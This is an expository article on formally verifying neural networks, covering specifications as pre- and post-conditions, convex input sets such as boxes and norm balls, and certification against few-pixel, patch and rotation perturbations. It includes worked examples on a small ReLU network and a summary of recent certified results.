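# Neural Network Safety Properties as Convex Pre- and Post-Conditions

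## What a pre-condition and a post-condition say about a network

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input of a stated kind. A proof needs an exact statement of this requirement, which in most of the field consists of two sets: a set X of inputs, and a set Y that must contain the output whenever the input is in X. X is the pre-condition, Y is the post-condition, and the pair is a specification. Researchers have written specifications for image classifiers, for a controller that keeps aircraft apart, and for networks that make predictions from census records. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that both conditions are most commonly linear, which means that each set has flat boundaries.

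### The network as a function

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, treats the network as a function f from one list of numbers to another. In a feedforward network, the standard case, data pass through a chain of layers and never loop back. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write each layer as σ(Wz + b), where z is the layer's input, W is a matrix of weights, b is a constant vector, and σ is a simple nonlinear function called the activation. Verification starts after training has fixed W and b. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

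A classifier outputs a list of scores, one per class, and its decision is normally the class with the highest score. Some networks reverse this convention, such as the aircraft controller, which picks the action with the lowest score (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Anyone who writes a post-condition for the controller has to know this.

The running example is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

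f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs fill a square with sides of length 1. The output f can represent an application's score, and the application is approved if f is at least 1.

On this square the formula simplifies. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative there, so the first ReLU changes nothing and contributes x1 + x2. For the other ReLU, Liu and colleagues supply the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, which rearranges to ReLU(x1 − x2) = max(x1, x2) − x2. Adding the two contributions cancels x2:

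f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + max(x1, x2) − x2 = x1 + max(x1, x2)

So f equals 2·x1 when x1 is the larger input, and x1 + x2 when x2 is larger. The input (0.5, 0.2) scores exactly 1 and is approved. Swapping the two numbers lowers the score to 0.7.

### From trying inputs to proving a claim

Every specification of the kind described above has the same general form:

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y

Suppose X is the whole square and Y is the interval from 0 to 2. The closed form proves this specification for all of the infinitely many points in the square, because x1 and max(x1, x2) both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Neither limit can be tighter, because f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, x2) = 2 for every x2 between 0 and 1.

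If we lower the upper limit to 1.99, the specification becomes false, since f(1, 0) = 2. But f exceeds 1.99 on only about half a percent of the square, in a thin strip along the edge where x1 = 1, so a tester who draws 100 inputs at random has roughly a 60 percent chance of seeing no failure. Realistic input spaces are much harder to test. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and if each pixel can vary between two limits, just trying every combination of extremes takes 2^784 runs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks one input vector, while a proof covers the entire admissible set.

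Machine learning's own standard of evidence is accuracy on a test set held back during training. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, point out that the justification for this standard is statistical and assumes that each example comes independently from the same distribution. Test accuracy is a reasonable way to estimate how often a network errs in ordinary use, but it offers little assurance where a single error is intolerable or an adversary chooses the inputs.

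Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea of pre- and post-conditions to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing took a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition, attached assertions to the stages of its flowchart, and had the checker confirm them one at a time. Robert Floyd developed the method in 1967. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. The general form above is the case where P is "x is in X", Q is the network and R is "f(x) is in Y".

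Some of Hoare's rules carry over directly. A proof remains valid if we shrink the pre-condition or enlarge the post-condition, so the result for the interval from 0 to 2 also holds for any smaller region inside the square and any interval containing that one. It does not by itself cover a larger region or a narrower interval. Hoare also had to assume that the program finishes, which a feedforward network always does because it has no loop that could run forever.

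Turing could state exactly what his routine ought to compute, but Albarghouthi notes that nobody can do the same for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi. People use neural networks for such tasks because no mathematical definition is available. A network's post-condition therefore describes some property that a good network ought to have and leaves the rest of its behaviour unspecified.

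### Proofs, counterexamples and "unknown"

Verifiers usually check whether X contains a counterexample, which is an input whose output falls outside Y. The point (1, 0) is a counterexample to the claim that f stays below 1.99, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the specification. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, stress that the property may still be false when an attack algorithm searches for a counterexample and finds none.

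A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, because they replace the network's true set of outputs with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains it. In the running example, bounding the two ReLUs separately gives upper bounds of 2 and 1, and hence an upper bound of 3 for f. A verifier that did this would have to return "unknown" for the true claim that f never exceeds 2. When this happens, complete verifiers split X into smaller regions and try again on each, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Usage of the terms varies somewhat. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023), for instance, calls a verifier sound only if it reports satisfaction exactly when the property is true, and uses "complete"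 to mean that it terminates.

Each problem in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, consists of a pre-condition, a post-condition, a network and a time limit. The scoring suggests how much verification researchers value soundness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points.

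Even a sound verifier usually proves its result about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign activation x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to roughly 0.93749994 at an input about three millionths larger. Manino and colleagues consider such discrepancies large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce.

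Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample that met the constraints to within a small tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues explain that this in effect changed the problem being solved. One tool could prove a specification, another could "refute" it with a point just outside X, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the pre-condition exactly. If the output violates the post-condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but its result no longer counts against another tool that reported a proof.

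### Convex sets and their simplest shapes

In the general form, X and Y can have any shape, but in practice verifiers work best with convex sets or sets built from convex pieces. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment between its tips passes outside it.

The most basic convex set for writing specifications is the half-space, the set of solutions to a single linear inequality such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1. In two dimensions, it is everything on one side of a straight line, including the line itself. A polytope is a bounded intersection of finitely many half-spaces. For example, the inequalities x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 define a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A box, which Liu and colleagues call a hyperrectangle, is a polytope that gives each coordinate a fixed lower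 and upper limit, so in the plane it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The square of inputs to the running example is a box. If it were rotated by 45 degrees, it would still be a polytope but no longer a box, because the range of one coordinate would depend on the value of the other. Boxes are popular partly because they are simple to write down. A box for a 784-pixel image takes 784 pairs of numbers.

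Many natural sets are not convex, including the set of inputs that the network in the running example approves. Both (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) score exactly 1 and are approved, but the point halfway between them, (0.25, 0.5), scores 0.75 and is not. The approved inputs still form the union of two polytopes, the rectangle where x1 ≥ 0.5 and the triangle where x1 + x2 ≥ 1. The usual remedy for a non-convex set is to split it into polytopes in this way, and Liu and colleagues note that finitely many polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded set to any accuracy. VNN-COMP accepts unions in both the pre-condition and the post-condition, and so does VNN-LIB 2.0, the standard format whose theory Roy, Antony and colleagues set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026).

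### How far a property reaches and how many runs it compares

A local property concerns inputs near one known reference input. In the running example, a local property might require approval for every input within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.2) in each coordinate. The network satisfies this property because x1 is at least 0.7 for all these inputs, so f is at least 1.4. A global property, such as the claim that f stays between 0 and 2 on the whole square, concerns every input in the stated operating region. Boetius and Leue consider the field's reliance on local properties a serious gap, because small regions around known data cover the input space only sparsely and guarantee nothing about inputs far from all of them.

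Properties also differ in how many runs of the network it takes to expose a violation. For the claim that f stays between 0 and 2, one run is enough. A relational property compares the outputs for two or more inputs, for example by requiring that raising x1 while x2 stays fixed never lowers f. A counterexample to that requirement is a pair of inputs, which a verifier can search for by treating two copies of the network as a single larger network, called a product network. One run is enough for robustness around a fixed image, even though this property compares an altered image with the original. Boetius and Leue explain that the original never changes, so its class enters the post-condition as a constant.

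The literature sometimes confuses how much of the input space a property covers with how many runs it involves. Cordeiro and colleagues describe "hyper-properties", the usual technical name for relational properties, as those that require guarantees for any input, not just inputs close to the data. The claim that f stays between 0 and 2 on the whole square would seem to fit that description, although a single run could refute it. Boetius and Leue instead define hyper-properties by the number of executions involved. Their definition is more useful to someone writing a specification, because it determines whether X is a set of inputs or a set of pairs.

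### Three families of specification

In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) write three popular kinds of property as a pre-condition that implies a post-condition. In a perturbation property, the pre-condition set X contains every input within a small distance of a reference input (a norm ball, when a norm measures the distance), and the post-condition set Y contains the outputs that keep the reference input's label.

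A global safety rule takes its pre-condition from the physical situation. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, the aircraft controller. It takes five measurements of its own aircraft and an intruder as input and picks one of five advisories. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Pham and Sun write that rule as five intervals, one for each measurement, and one restriction on the label.

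Individual fairness, in Pham and Sun's version, requires the same decision for any two people whose records differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Its pre-condition is a set of pairs of such records. No reference input supplies the correct label, so the post-condition can only require that the two decisions agree.

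## Input sets: boxes, norm balls and the small-perturbation property

Albarghouthi calls robustness to small perturbations the most-studied correctness property of neural networks, in part because it applies to almost any classifier. For example, inaudible noise should not change how a recording is classified, and a minor change to a piece of malware should not cause a detector to label it safe. The post-condition is nearly the same in each case, requiring that the classifier's decision stay the same. Most of the work of writing such a specification is in the pre-condition, which must define which changes count as small.

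### Three ways to measure a small change

The usual definition takes a reference input x0 and a radius ε, and puts into X every input whose distance from x0 is at most ε. This set is a norm ball. Its shape depends on how we measure the change d = x − x0, and three measures are common:

- the l_∞ norm, ‖d‖_∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate
- the l_2 norm, ‖d‖_2, is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of d1² + ... + dn²
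- the l_1 norm, ‖d‖_1, is the total change, |d1| + ... + |dn|

For an image, an l_∞ ball lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to ε at the same time, like faint noise over the whole picture. An l_1 ball limits the total size of the changes, which can all fall on one pixel or be spread over hundreds. An l_2 ball limits the sum of the squared changes, so one large change counts for more than many small changes with the same total.

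If a network's inputs are sensor readings with the same known tolerance, and all of them can be wrong at once, the l_∞ ball is the natural choice. If the tolerances differ, or the sensors use different units, such as metres and degrees, a box with its own width for each coordinate is better than any ball. An l_1 ball would suit an attacker who can falsify readings only by a limited total amount.

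In the plane, the l_∞ ball is a square, the l_2 ball is a disc and the l_1 ball is a square rotated by 45 degrees. With centre (0.2, 0.7) and radius 0.1, the l_∞ ball is the box 0.1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.3, 0.6 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.8. The l_1 ball needs four linear inequalities, one for each choice of signs in ±(x1 − 0.2) ± (x2 − 0.7) ≤ 0.1. In n dimensions it needs 2^n inequalities, but a standard reformulation reduces this to 2n + 1 by adding a variable t_i for each coordinate. It requires −t_i ≤ d_i ≤ t_i, where d_i is the offset from the centre in coordinate i, and requires the t_i to add up to at most the radius ε. The disc needs a quadratic constraint, (x1 − 0.2)² + (x2 − 0.7)² ≤ 0.01, because no finite list of linear inequalities describes it. Users of a tool that accepts only linear constraints therefore have to enclose the disc in a polytope.

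All three balls are convex. For the same ε, the l_1 ball lies inside the l_2 ball, which lies inside the l_∞ ball, so a proof for the l_∞ ball covers the other two. The balls differ much more in size for images than in the plane. In a 784-pixel image, a corner of the l_∞ ball of radius 0.1 lies at an l_2 distance of 2.8 from the centre and at an l_1 distance of 78.4. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the vast majority of work on local robustness uses the l_∞ ball.

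### Local robustness and the range of valid inputs

A classifier f is locally robust at x0 if

for all x in D with ‖x − x0‖_p ≤ ε, the highest-scoring class of f(x) is the highest-scoring class of f(x0)

Here D is the set of valid inputs, such as images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. The definition does not require the class to be correct. A network that classifies a 7 as a 1 throughout the ball is still locally robust there, so researchers usually exclude misclassified images before counting the robust ones.

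Restricting inputs to D means that a black pixel, with value 0, can only become lighter. Its interval runs from 0 to ε instead of from −ε to ε. Clipping an l_∞ ball to D produces another box, in which coordinate i runs from max(0, x0_i − ε) to min(1, x0_i + ε). A clipped l_1 or l_2 ball is no longer a ball, but it is still convex because the intersection of convex sets is convex.

Leaving out the clipping can make a true specification look false. In the running example, suppose x0 = (0.95, 0.3), ε = 0.1 in the l_∞ norm, and the post-condition is f ≤ 2. Without clipping, a verifier would report the counterexample (1.05, 0.3), where f = 2.1. No valid input has a coordinate of 1.05, and f never exceeds 2 over the clipped ball.

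Local proofs leave gaps even when every image in a test set has its own proof. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the l_∞ distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour, and the closest pair was 0.33 apart, so balls of radius 0.16 around the test images would not touch.

### The worst case of a linear function

Norm balls are popular in large part because there is a formula for the worst case of a linear function a·x = a1·x1 + ... + an·xn over the ball. Dvijotham and colleagues recall the l_2 version, which determines the robustness of a purely linear classifier in one line. The same reasoning works for every l_p norm with p from 1 to ∞.

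Write x = x0 + d. Then a·x = a·x0 + a·d, and since a·x0 is fixed, the task is to make a·d as small as possible while ‖d‖_p ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality states that |a·d| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖d‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, where 1/∞ counts as 0. Therefore a·d can never be less than −ε‖a‖_q. Some d in the ball always reaches this limit, so

the minimum of a·x over the ball is a·x0 − ε‖a‖_q

and the maximum is a·x0 + ε‖a‖_q. The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. The l_∞ and l_1 norms are each other's duals, and the l_2 norm is its own.

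The perturbations that reach the minimum show why the norms pair up this way. In an l_∞ ball, every coordinate can move by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the result, so the result falls by ε(|a1| + ... + |an|). In an l_1 ball, the minimum is reached by changing only the coordinate whose coefficient has the largest absolute value, which lowers the result by ε times that value. In an l_2 ball, the minimizing perturbation is d = −εa/‖a‖_2, which points directly opposite a.

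A value of ε means little without the norm. Suppose a linear score gives each of 784 pixels a coefficient of 0.01. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower the score by up to 0.784 in the l_∞ ball, 0.028 in the l_2 ball and 0.001 in the l_1 ball.

In the running example, whether the property holds depends on the norm. At x0 = (0.2, 0.7), the network's score is 0.9, and the post-condition is f ≤ 1.05. Every input within 0.1 of x0, in any of the three norms, has x1 ≤ 0.3 and x2 ≥ 0.6. Since x2 is always the larger input, f equals x1 + x2 at all these points. This function is linear with a = (1, 1), so the formula is exact.

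| Ball of radius 0.1 | Dual norm of (1, 1) | Largest output | Where it occurs | f ≤ 1.05? | Largest radius for which f ≤ 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 2 | 1.1 | (0.3, 0.8) | fails | 0.075 |
| l_2 | about 1.41 | about 1.04 | about (0.271, 0.771) | holds | about 0.106 |
| l_1 | 1 | 1.0 | anywhere from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.8) | holds | 0.15 |

The point (0.3, 0.8) breaks the post-condition by raising both inputs by the full 0.1, which only the l_∞ ball allows.

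Many verifiers enclose a network between linear functions, because real networks are not linear over a whole ball, and then need the worst case of those functions over X. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore require only that X be bounded and that linear functions be easy to maximise over it. X need not be convex. One of their examples is the set of inputs that differ from x0 in at most k coordinates, each by at most ε, which is not convex when k < n. If we ignore clipping, the minimum of a·x over this set is a·x0 minus ε times the sum of the k largest |a_i|. This is the same formula as for the l_1 ball when k = 1 and for the l_∞ ball when k = n.

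### Perturbations that do not form a convex set

In a few-pixel attack, the attacker picks at most t pixels and gives them any valid values. The set of possible images is called an l_0 ball, because the l_0 "norm" counts the coordinates that differ from zero. Its radius limits how many pixels change but not by how much, so the set would be unbounded without the restriction to D. With t = 1, the l_0 ball around (0.2, 0.7) in the running example is a cross made of the horizontal and vertical lines through that point, cut off at the edges of the square. It contains (1, 0.7) and (0.2, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.6, 0.85), because both coordinates have changed there.

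A patch attack alters one contiguous region of an image, such as the area under a sticker, and the person writing the specification does not know where that region will be. The set of images such an attack can produce is not convex either. Averaging an image that has a sticker in the top left corner with one that has it in the bottom right gives an image with two faint stickers, which is outside the set because two separate regions have changed.

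In a word-substitution attack, the attacker replaces words with synonyms. A language classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, so the sentences an attacker can produce from a limited choice of synonyms correspond to a finite set of separate points.

A rotated image depends only on the angle, but as the angle changes, the image traces a curve through a space with one dimension per pixel. The set of rotated images is generally not convex, because averaging two of them produces a double exposure rather than another rotated image. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, explain how the curve arises. To find a pixel's new value, we rotate its position back to the matching point in the original image and interpolate between the four pixels around that point. As the angle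 grows, the value rises and falls, with kinks where the point crosses from one group of four pixels to the next.

### Splitting the set into convex pieces

One remedy is to divide X into convex pieces and verify each one. This loses no precision, because a specification holds on a union exactly when it holds on every piece. The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces.

For an l_0 ball, each choice of t pixels gives one box, in which those pixels range over all valid values and the others stay fixed. A 28×28 image has 784 such boxes for one pixel and 306,936 for two. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives about 2.4 × 10^12 for five. A verifier that checked a million of those boxes per second would need about four weeks for one image.

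Patches are less demanding to check, since a 5×5 patch has only 576 possible positions in a 28×28 image. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes checking every position as computationally prohibitive. Whether this is true for a single patch on a small image depends on how much computation each check takes. The description fits several patches better, since even two patches have over 165,000 possible pairs of positions.

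Sentences can be even easier to verify. If a sentence has 20 words with five synonyms each and the attacker may replace up to two, there are only 4,851 variants including the original, so running the network on all of them is enough to verify the property. If the attacker may replace any number of words, there are about 3.7 × 10^15 variants.

Verifiers for few-pixel attacks reduce the number of checks by using larger, overlapping sets of pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) builds on a method that chooses sets of k pixels, with k larger than t, so that every set of t pixels falls inside at least one of them. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. Three checks can then replace six, but each is harder to pass because three pixels vary at once. When a check fails, the verifier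 splits that set into smaller ones.

### Enclosing the set in its convex hull

The other remedy is to replace X with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Any property proved for the hull also holds for X, but a counterexample found in the hull may lie outside X.

Suppose the running example receives one word, embedded as two numbers, and that two synonyms have the embeddings (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The post-condition is approval, f ≥ 1. Both words score exactly 1, so the specification holds. Their convex hull is the line segment between them, and its midpoint (0.25, 0.5) scores 0.75, so a verifier that used the hull would report a failure at an input that corresponds to no word. The smallest box around the two points also contains (0, 0), which scores 0. A verifier that treats the two words as separate pieces can check the specification with two runs of the network.

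The hull would cause no false alarm in this network for a post-condition that sets an upper limit, such as f ≤ 1, because f is convex. A convex function's value at any point in the hull is no larger than its value at some point in the original set. Deeper networks are generally not convex, so the hull can cause false alarms for both upper and lower limits.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the exact convex hull of an l_0 ball. If each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the room it has in that direction, the hull is the set of valid inputs whose fractions add up to at most t. In the cross around (0.2, 0.7), raising x1 to 0.6 uses half of the available room, as does raising x2 to 0.85. These fractions add up to 1, so (0.6, 0.85) lies on the boundary of the hull for t = 1.

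A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its hull, so Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen can compute the minimum without constructing the hull. They find the most that each pixel could lower the function, then subtract the t largest reductions from its value at the reference input. In one example, three inputs range from −1 to 1, the reference input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and the function is 2·y1 − 3·y2 + 7·y3, which equals 3.95 at that input. The three inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If two of them may change, the minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. The surrounding box, which lets all three change, gives −12. They also tried dropping the limits on valid inputs and keeping only the limit on the sum of fractions. The most influential input can then change by twice its valid amount, which gives −19.15.

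In high dimensions, this last set has almost the same volume as the hull, yet in their experiments with more than four changed pixels it did worse than the box, whose volume is far larger. The volume an enclosure adds is therefore a poor predictor of how much precision it loses. Because a linear function reaches its extremes at corners, a few long, thin corners can greatly reduce precision while adding hardly any volume.

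Even with the exact hull, one check of the whole l_0 ball often fails. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this with a single changed pixel. Their method proved 94 of the 97 balls known to be robust on a fully connected MNIST network, but none of 94 on the largest convolutional MNIST network. It also proved none on any network for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The hull is not the only cause of these failures, because the method also approximates the ReLUs, and those approximations loosen when the input set is large.

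Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen had a similar problem when verifying the l_∞ balls of several similar images together. Enclosing the balls in one set at the input added so many spurious inputs that most of the proofs failed. More proofs succeeded when they followed each ball separately through the first layers and merged them at an intermediate layer, where the network already represents images of the same class in similar ways.

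Patches also have hull-like enclosures. Nakagawa and colleagues divide the image into non-overlapping groups of pixels and let an attacker change k groups, each by at most ε in the l_2 norm. Their most successful convex enclosure, Group-Lasso, drops the limit on the number of groups and requires only that the l_2 changes of all groups add up to at most kε. Because the groups are fixed, a sticker that straddles a boundary changes two or more of them, so a proof for k = 1 does not cover it. Covering an opaque sticker also requires a large ε, up to 4 for a group of 16 pixels that can each change from black to white.

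### Combining pieces and hulls

The most effective current methods enclose large pieces of the l_0 ball and split them only when necessary. FocusBranch, the verifier of Deng and colleagues, describes each piece by a set S of pixels and a number l, and allows at most t − l changed pixels outside S. For example, if t = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 can change together, but 2, 4, 5 and 7 cannot, because three of them lie outside S. A formula like the one for the whole l_0 ball gives the exact minimum of a linear function over the piece. If the resulting bound is too weak, FocusBranch either shrinks S or adds a pixel to it and raises l. When it cannot split a piece further, it uses an exact solver.

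Rotations need both remedies even for a small range of angles, because the rotated images trace a curve. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, divide the range into intervals. Within each interval, they compute a pixel's value at several sample angles and find the straight line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap. They then use a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change to lower the line enough that it also stays below the values between samples. The same procedure gives a line above the pixel's values. They attach this calculation to the network as an extra first layer, so the person writing the specification only has to supply an interval of angles, which is a one-dimensional box.

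According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), an earlier tool, Semantify-NN, put the transformation in front of the network to reuse software made for norm balls, but the resulting bounds are often too loose to be informative. Cohen and colleagues attribute the looseness to bounding each step of the transformation (cosines, maxima and so on) separately, whereas their lines bound the whole transformation at once.

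Batten and colleagues instead tightened the enclosure by using two lines below each pixel's curve and two above. On a small convolutional network, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and no splitting, this let them certify 48 percent of 50 MNIST images, up from 20 percent. They avoided splitting where they could because each piece took a lot of computation to verify.

Cohen and colleagues made each piece faster to compute, so they could use more of them. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the tighter enclosure certified 91 of 98 correctly classified MNIST images with ten intervals, in 28.3 seconds per image. The single lines certified 86 with ten intervals, and all 98 with sixty intervals in 0.40 seconds per image. The times are not directly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues used a graphics processor and Batten and colleagues did not, but the numbers of certified images suggest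 that, for rotations, finer splitting helps more than a tighter enclosure.

### Recent certified results

The table gives some results for few-pixel attacks and rotations. The neuron counts for the rotation networks follow from their published layer sizes.

| Perturbation | Network | Certified images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | MNIST, fully connected, 384 neurons | 49 of 61 | Deng and colleagues |
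| 5 pixels | MNIST, convolutional, 4,504 neurons | 72 of 76 | Deng and colleagues |
| 3 pixels | MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 neurons | 8 of 9 | Deng and colleagues |
| 6 pixels | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 4,504 neurons | 4 of 47 | Deng and colleagues |
| 3 pixels | CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 neurons | 4 of 5 | Deng and colleagues |
| Rotation up to 30° either way | MNIST, convolutional, about 9,600 neurons | 98 of 98 | Cohen and colleagues |
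| Rotation up to 10° either way | CIFAR-10, convolutional, about 45,000 neurons | 65 of 74 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Rotation up to 5° either way | TinyImageNet, five convolutional and two fully connected layers | 18 of 59 | Cohen and colleagues |

The two groups of rows use different totals. For rotations, the total is the number of images that the network classifies correctly. For few-pixel attacks, Deng and colleagues also excluded every image for which they already knew of a successful attack, which raises the proportion certified. The 384-neuron network classified 99 images correctly, so the 49 certified images are about half of those, not the 80 percent that the table might suggest.

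FocusBranch certified 99.8 percent of the remaining images across 13 networks against changes to three pixels. Deng and colleagues also tested changes to five pixels on 11 of those networks. In that test, FocusBranch certified 641 of 740 images (86.6 percent), while the best earlier verifier certified 375.

An image without a certificate may still be robust. The certified proportion is therefore a lower bound on the robust proportion, and attacks give an upper bound (Maleki and Adibi, 2026, *Cascading Robustness Verification*). For one MNIST network under l_∞ perturbations, Maleki and Adibi certified 36 percent of the images and put the upper bound at 48 percent, leaving 12 percent undecided.

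For patch attacks, Nakagawa and colleagues certified 91 percent of images on a network trained to resist attacks, compared with at most 70 percent for earlier methods. Part of that gain comes from the specification, because the earlier methods allowed changes across the entire image, and a network may well withstand a patch but not a change to every pixel. A comparison with a version that kept the exact limit on the number of groups measures Group-Lasso's precision more directly. Group-Lasso loosened the computed worst case by 0.34 percent on average and took less than 3 percent of the time.

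Some certificates against patches guarantee that the system will detect any harmful patch on a certified image, even if the patch changes the network's decision. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Chan, 2025) does this by covering parts of an image with masks and comparing the network's predictions on the masked copies.

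## Output constraints: half-spaces, margins and alternatives

For a network with a single output, the post-condition is often an interval. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, trained a network that steers a small gliding drone by moving its centre of mass. The network's output can range from 0.181 to 0.193, but when the drone is close to its intended path and at a suitable angle, the output must stay between 0.184 and 0.19. This interval is the overlap of two half-spaces, each defined by one linear inequality. A classifier has one output per class, and its post-conditions usually compare these outputs.

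### One inequality per rival class

Let y1, ..., yK be the scores of a classifier with K classes. Then "the class stays c" means

y_c − y_j ≥ 0 for every class j other than c

The left-hand side is the margin of c over j. Each inequality defines a half-space, and a classifier for the ten MNIST digits needs nine of them. Their intersection is convex, and it is unbounded because adding the same number to every score leaves all the margins unchanged. Since the outputs over a bounded X are bounded, we can intersect the set with a large enough box to get a polytope without changing the specification.

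A verifier can check the margins one at a time, as Dvijotham and colleagues note for any post-condition made of several linear constraints. All nine margins are non-negative at every input exactly when each margin, checked separately, is non-negative at every input. The worst-case input may differ between margins, but any input that makes even one margin negative refutes the whole specification.

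*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) requires the smallest margin to be positive. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) requires only that y_c equal the highest score, which allows ties. In a tie, the decision depends on how the surrounding software picks between equal scores, so requiring a positive margin is safer.

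Bounding a margin directly is better than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting. Suppose the running example had a second class with score g = x1 + x2, the output of the network's first ReLU. On the square, f and g both range from 0 to 2, so the separate bounds allow a margin f − g as low as −2. But f − g equals max(x1, x2) − x2, which is never negative. The two scores rise and fall together, so subtracting them cancels most of the variation.

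### When the forbidden set is convex

The property "the class stays c" allows a convex set of outputs. The outputs it forbids form a union of half-spaces, one for each other class that could score higher than c.

For "action k is never chosen", the forbidden set is convex rather than the allowed set. The forbidden set contains the outputs where k's score is at least as high as every other score, so it is an intersection of half-spaces. The allowed set is a union of half-spaces, because only one other action needs to score higher than k. Flinkow and colleagues explain that controllers often have rules of this kind because designers want to exclude an unsafe action without dictating which safe one to take. For example, the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously close leaves open which of the four safe actions to take.

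A verifier cannot check the alternatives in a union separately. Take the running example with the rule that f never lies strictly between 0.9 and 1.1, so that every decision is clear-cut. The forbidden set is an interval, which is convex, and the allowed set has two parts, f ≤ 0.9 and f ≥ 1.1. Let X consist of two boxes:

- in box A, x1 is between 0 and 0.3 and x2 is between 0 and 0.5, so f is at most 0.8
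- in box B, x1 is between 0.6 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 1, so f is at least 1.2

The rule holds on X, although neither inequality holds throughout X, since f ≤ 0.9 fails in box B and f ≥ 1.1 fails in box A. Testing the inequalities separately would therefore produce a counterexample to each without showing whether the rule holds. To prove the rule, a verifier must show that no single input violates both inequalities, with f above 0.9 and below 1.1.

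The rule does not hold for every input in the square. The input (0.5, 0.2) scores exactly 1, and f falls in the forbidden interval on about 14.5 percent of the square. Retraining cannot fix this if the network must still give both clear approvals and clear refusals. A ReLU network is continuous, so if it scores 0.8 at one point of the square and 1.2 at another, it takes every value in between along the segment joining the two points. For a single output and a connected X, the rule can therefore hold only if all the scores lie on the same side of the forbidden interval.

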